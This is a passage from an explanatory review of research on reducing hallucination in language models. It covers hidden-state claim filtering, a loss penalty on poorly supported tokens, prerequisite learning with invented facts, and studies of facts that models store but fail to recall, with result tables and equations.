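Researchers can estimate what a model knows from its hidden states as well as by asking it questions. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) had three 7-billion-parameter chat models write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms, then split the texts into claims. They used a simple classifier to predict, from the hidden state at the end of each claim, whether the claim was true. They trained the classifier on claims about a separate group of subjects, labelled by comparison with Wikipedia.

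The researchers kept the claims that the classifier accepted, merged them into new training texts, and compared these texts with other data sources. They gave every version the same number of claims per example so that length would not decide the outcome. The table shows the percentage of supported claims in new biographies.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
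| No further training | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Model's own claims, chosen at random | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Own claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| Own claims that the classifier accepts | 76.6 | 62.1 | 65.9 |

Choosing claims by hidden states gave the highest score for every model and kind of text, though its lead over checking against Wikipedia was only 0.1 points for Llama 2's plot summaries. This is surprising because the same fact-checking program applied the Wikipedia filter and scored the final answers, which should have favoured that filter. Like Evidence Rewrite, the Wikipedia filter may keep lucky guesses about things the model doesn't firmly know. Refusals do not explain the difference for Mistral, which declined to write 29% of biographies after training on claims chosen by hidden states and 27% after training on Wikipedia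 text.

The comparison with no further training is less fair because training cut Mistral's output from 63 claims per biography to about 10, so it became more accurate partly by writing much less. Applying the classifier also takes less computation than generating ten answers per claim, but it requires labelled examples and access to the model's hidden states.

### Keeping the facts in the targets

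Developers can also leave the text of the targets alone and weaken what the model learns from it. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, add a penalty on tokens that state poorly supported facts:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average}\big[-(1-w_t)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's probability for the target token, and $w_t$ ranges from 0 for an unsupported claim to 1 for a fully supported one. The penalty keeps the model from assigning too high a probability to a doubtful claim. Xu and colleagues report better results on factual tests than with ordinary fine-tuning, but a larger $\lambda$ can reduce general ability.

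The method skips the penalty whenever multiplying $p_t$ by $w_t$, and sharing the remaining probability among the other tokens, would make another token more probable than the target. This always happens when $w_t$ is zero, so the method never penalizes claims with no support at all.

Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, change the model to suit the targets. They first teach it the facts that the targets need, and only then the task. Each stage trains its own LoRA correction to the original weights $\theta_0$:

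$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{know}}} L(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}};\ \text{facts}), \qquad \min_{\Delta_{\text{skill}}} L(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}};\ \text{task}).$$

During the second stage, the model already knows every fact in the targets, so they don't train it to guess. Afterwards, the researchers discard $\Delta_{\text{know}}$ and use $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$, so the model has to apply the skill to what it learned in pre-training.

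The facts can be fictional because they are temporary. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people, then gave different knowledge corrections different facts about the same person, with targets that matched those facts, so the skill correction could fit all the targets only by using whichever facts were present. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on biographies of real people.

| Training method | Claims correct (%) | Claims per biography |
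|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.7 | 20.8 |
| FLAME | 30.3 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on known people only | 41.2 | 15.4 |
| Invented people, without teaching the facts first | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Invented people, facts first | 45.3 | 16.0 |

The last two rows use the same invented biographies, and accuracy nearly triples when the model learns the facts beforehand. Training on GPT-4's paraphrases of the real biographies gave only 34.8%, so imitation of GPT-4 does not explain the gain. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, false claims per biography fell from about 14 to 9, while correct ones stayed at about 7. This is a better trade-off than Recall Rewrite achieved, although the models and tests differ. On short questions the gain was small, from 46.4% to 47.9%.

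The researchers also tested whether the skill draws on stored facts. They made two new knowledge corrections that disagreed about the same invented people. In one, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist, and in the other she was an architect. With either correction, the model gave the matching answer about 95% of the time. With neither, it did no better than a model that had never seen invented people. The method has so far covered biographies, medical summaries and short questions. A varied instruction dataset would be harder because its answers mix many facts with reasoning and advice.

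### Facts that are stored but not recalled

All methods that delete unfamiliar claims treat failure to recall a fact as a sign that the model lacks it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a model had to name the club where Oasis played its first show and the band that played its first show at that club.

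GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models in 2025, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't directly recall 26% to 34%. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, and could directly recall 63.3% of those it had stored. For the most-visited pages, it had stored 99.5% of the facts and could directly recall 84.6% of those.

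When the models designed for reasoning reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. The questions needed no chain of inference, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find the fact. The paper's definition of storage also depends on behaviour, and a passage can make an answer easier to guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

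For a large model, many of the claims that Recall Rewrite deletes may therefore be facts the model has stored. Deleting them could do harm, since Gekhman and colleagues found that facts a model recalled only some of the time were the most useful training examples. It might be better to keep them and train the model to reason before stating them. The case for deletion is stronger for small models like those Becker and colleagues used. In the Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters had not stored and could not work out 85% of facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion.
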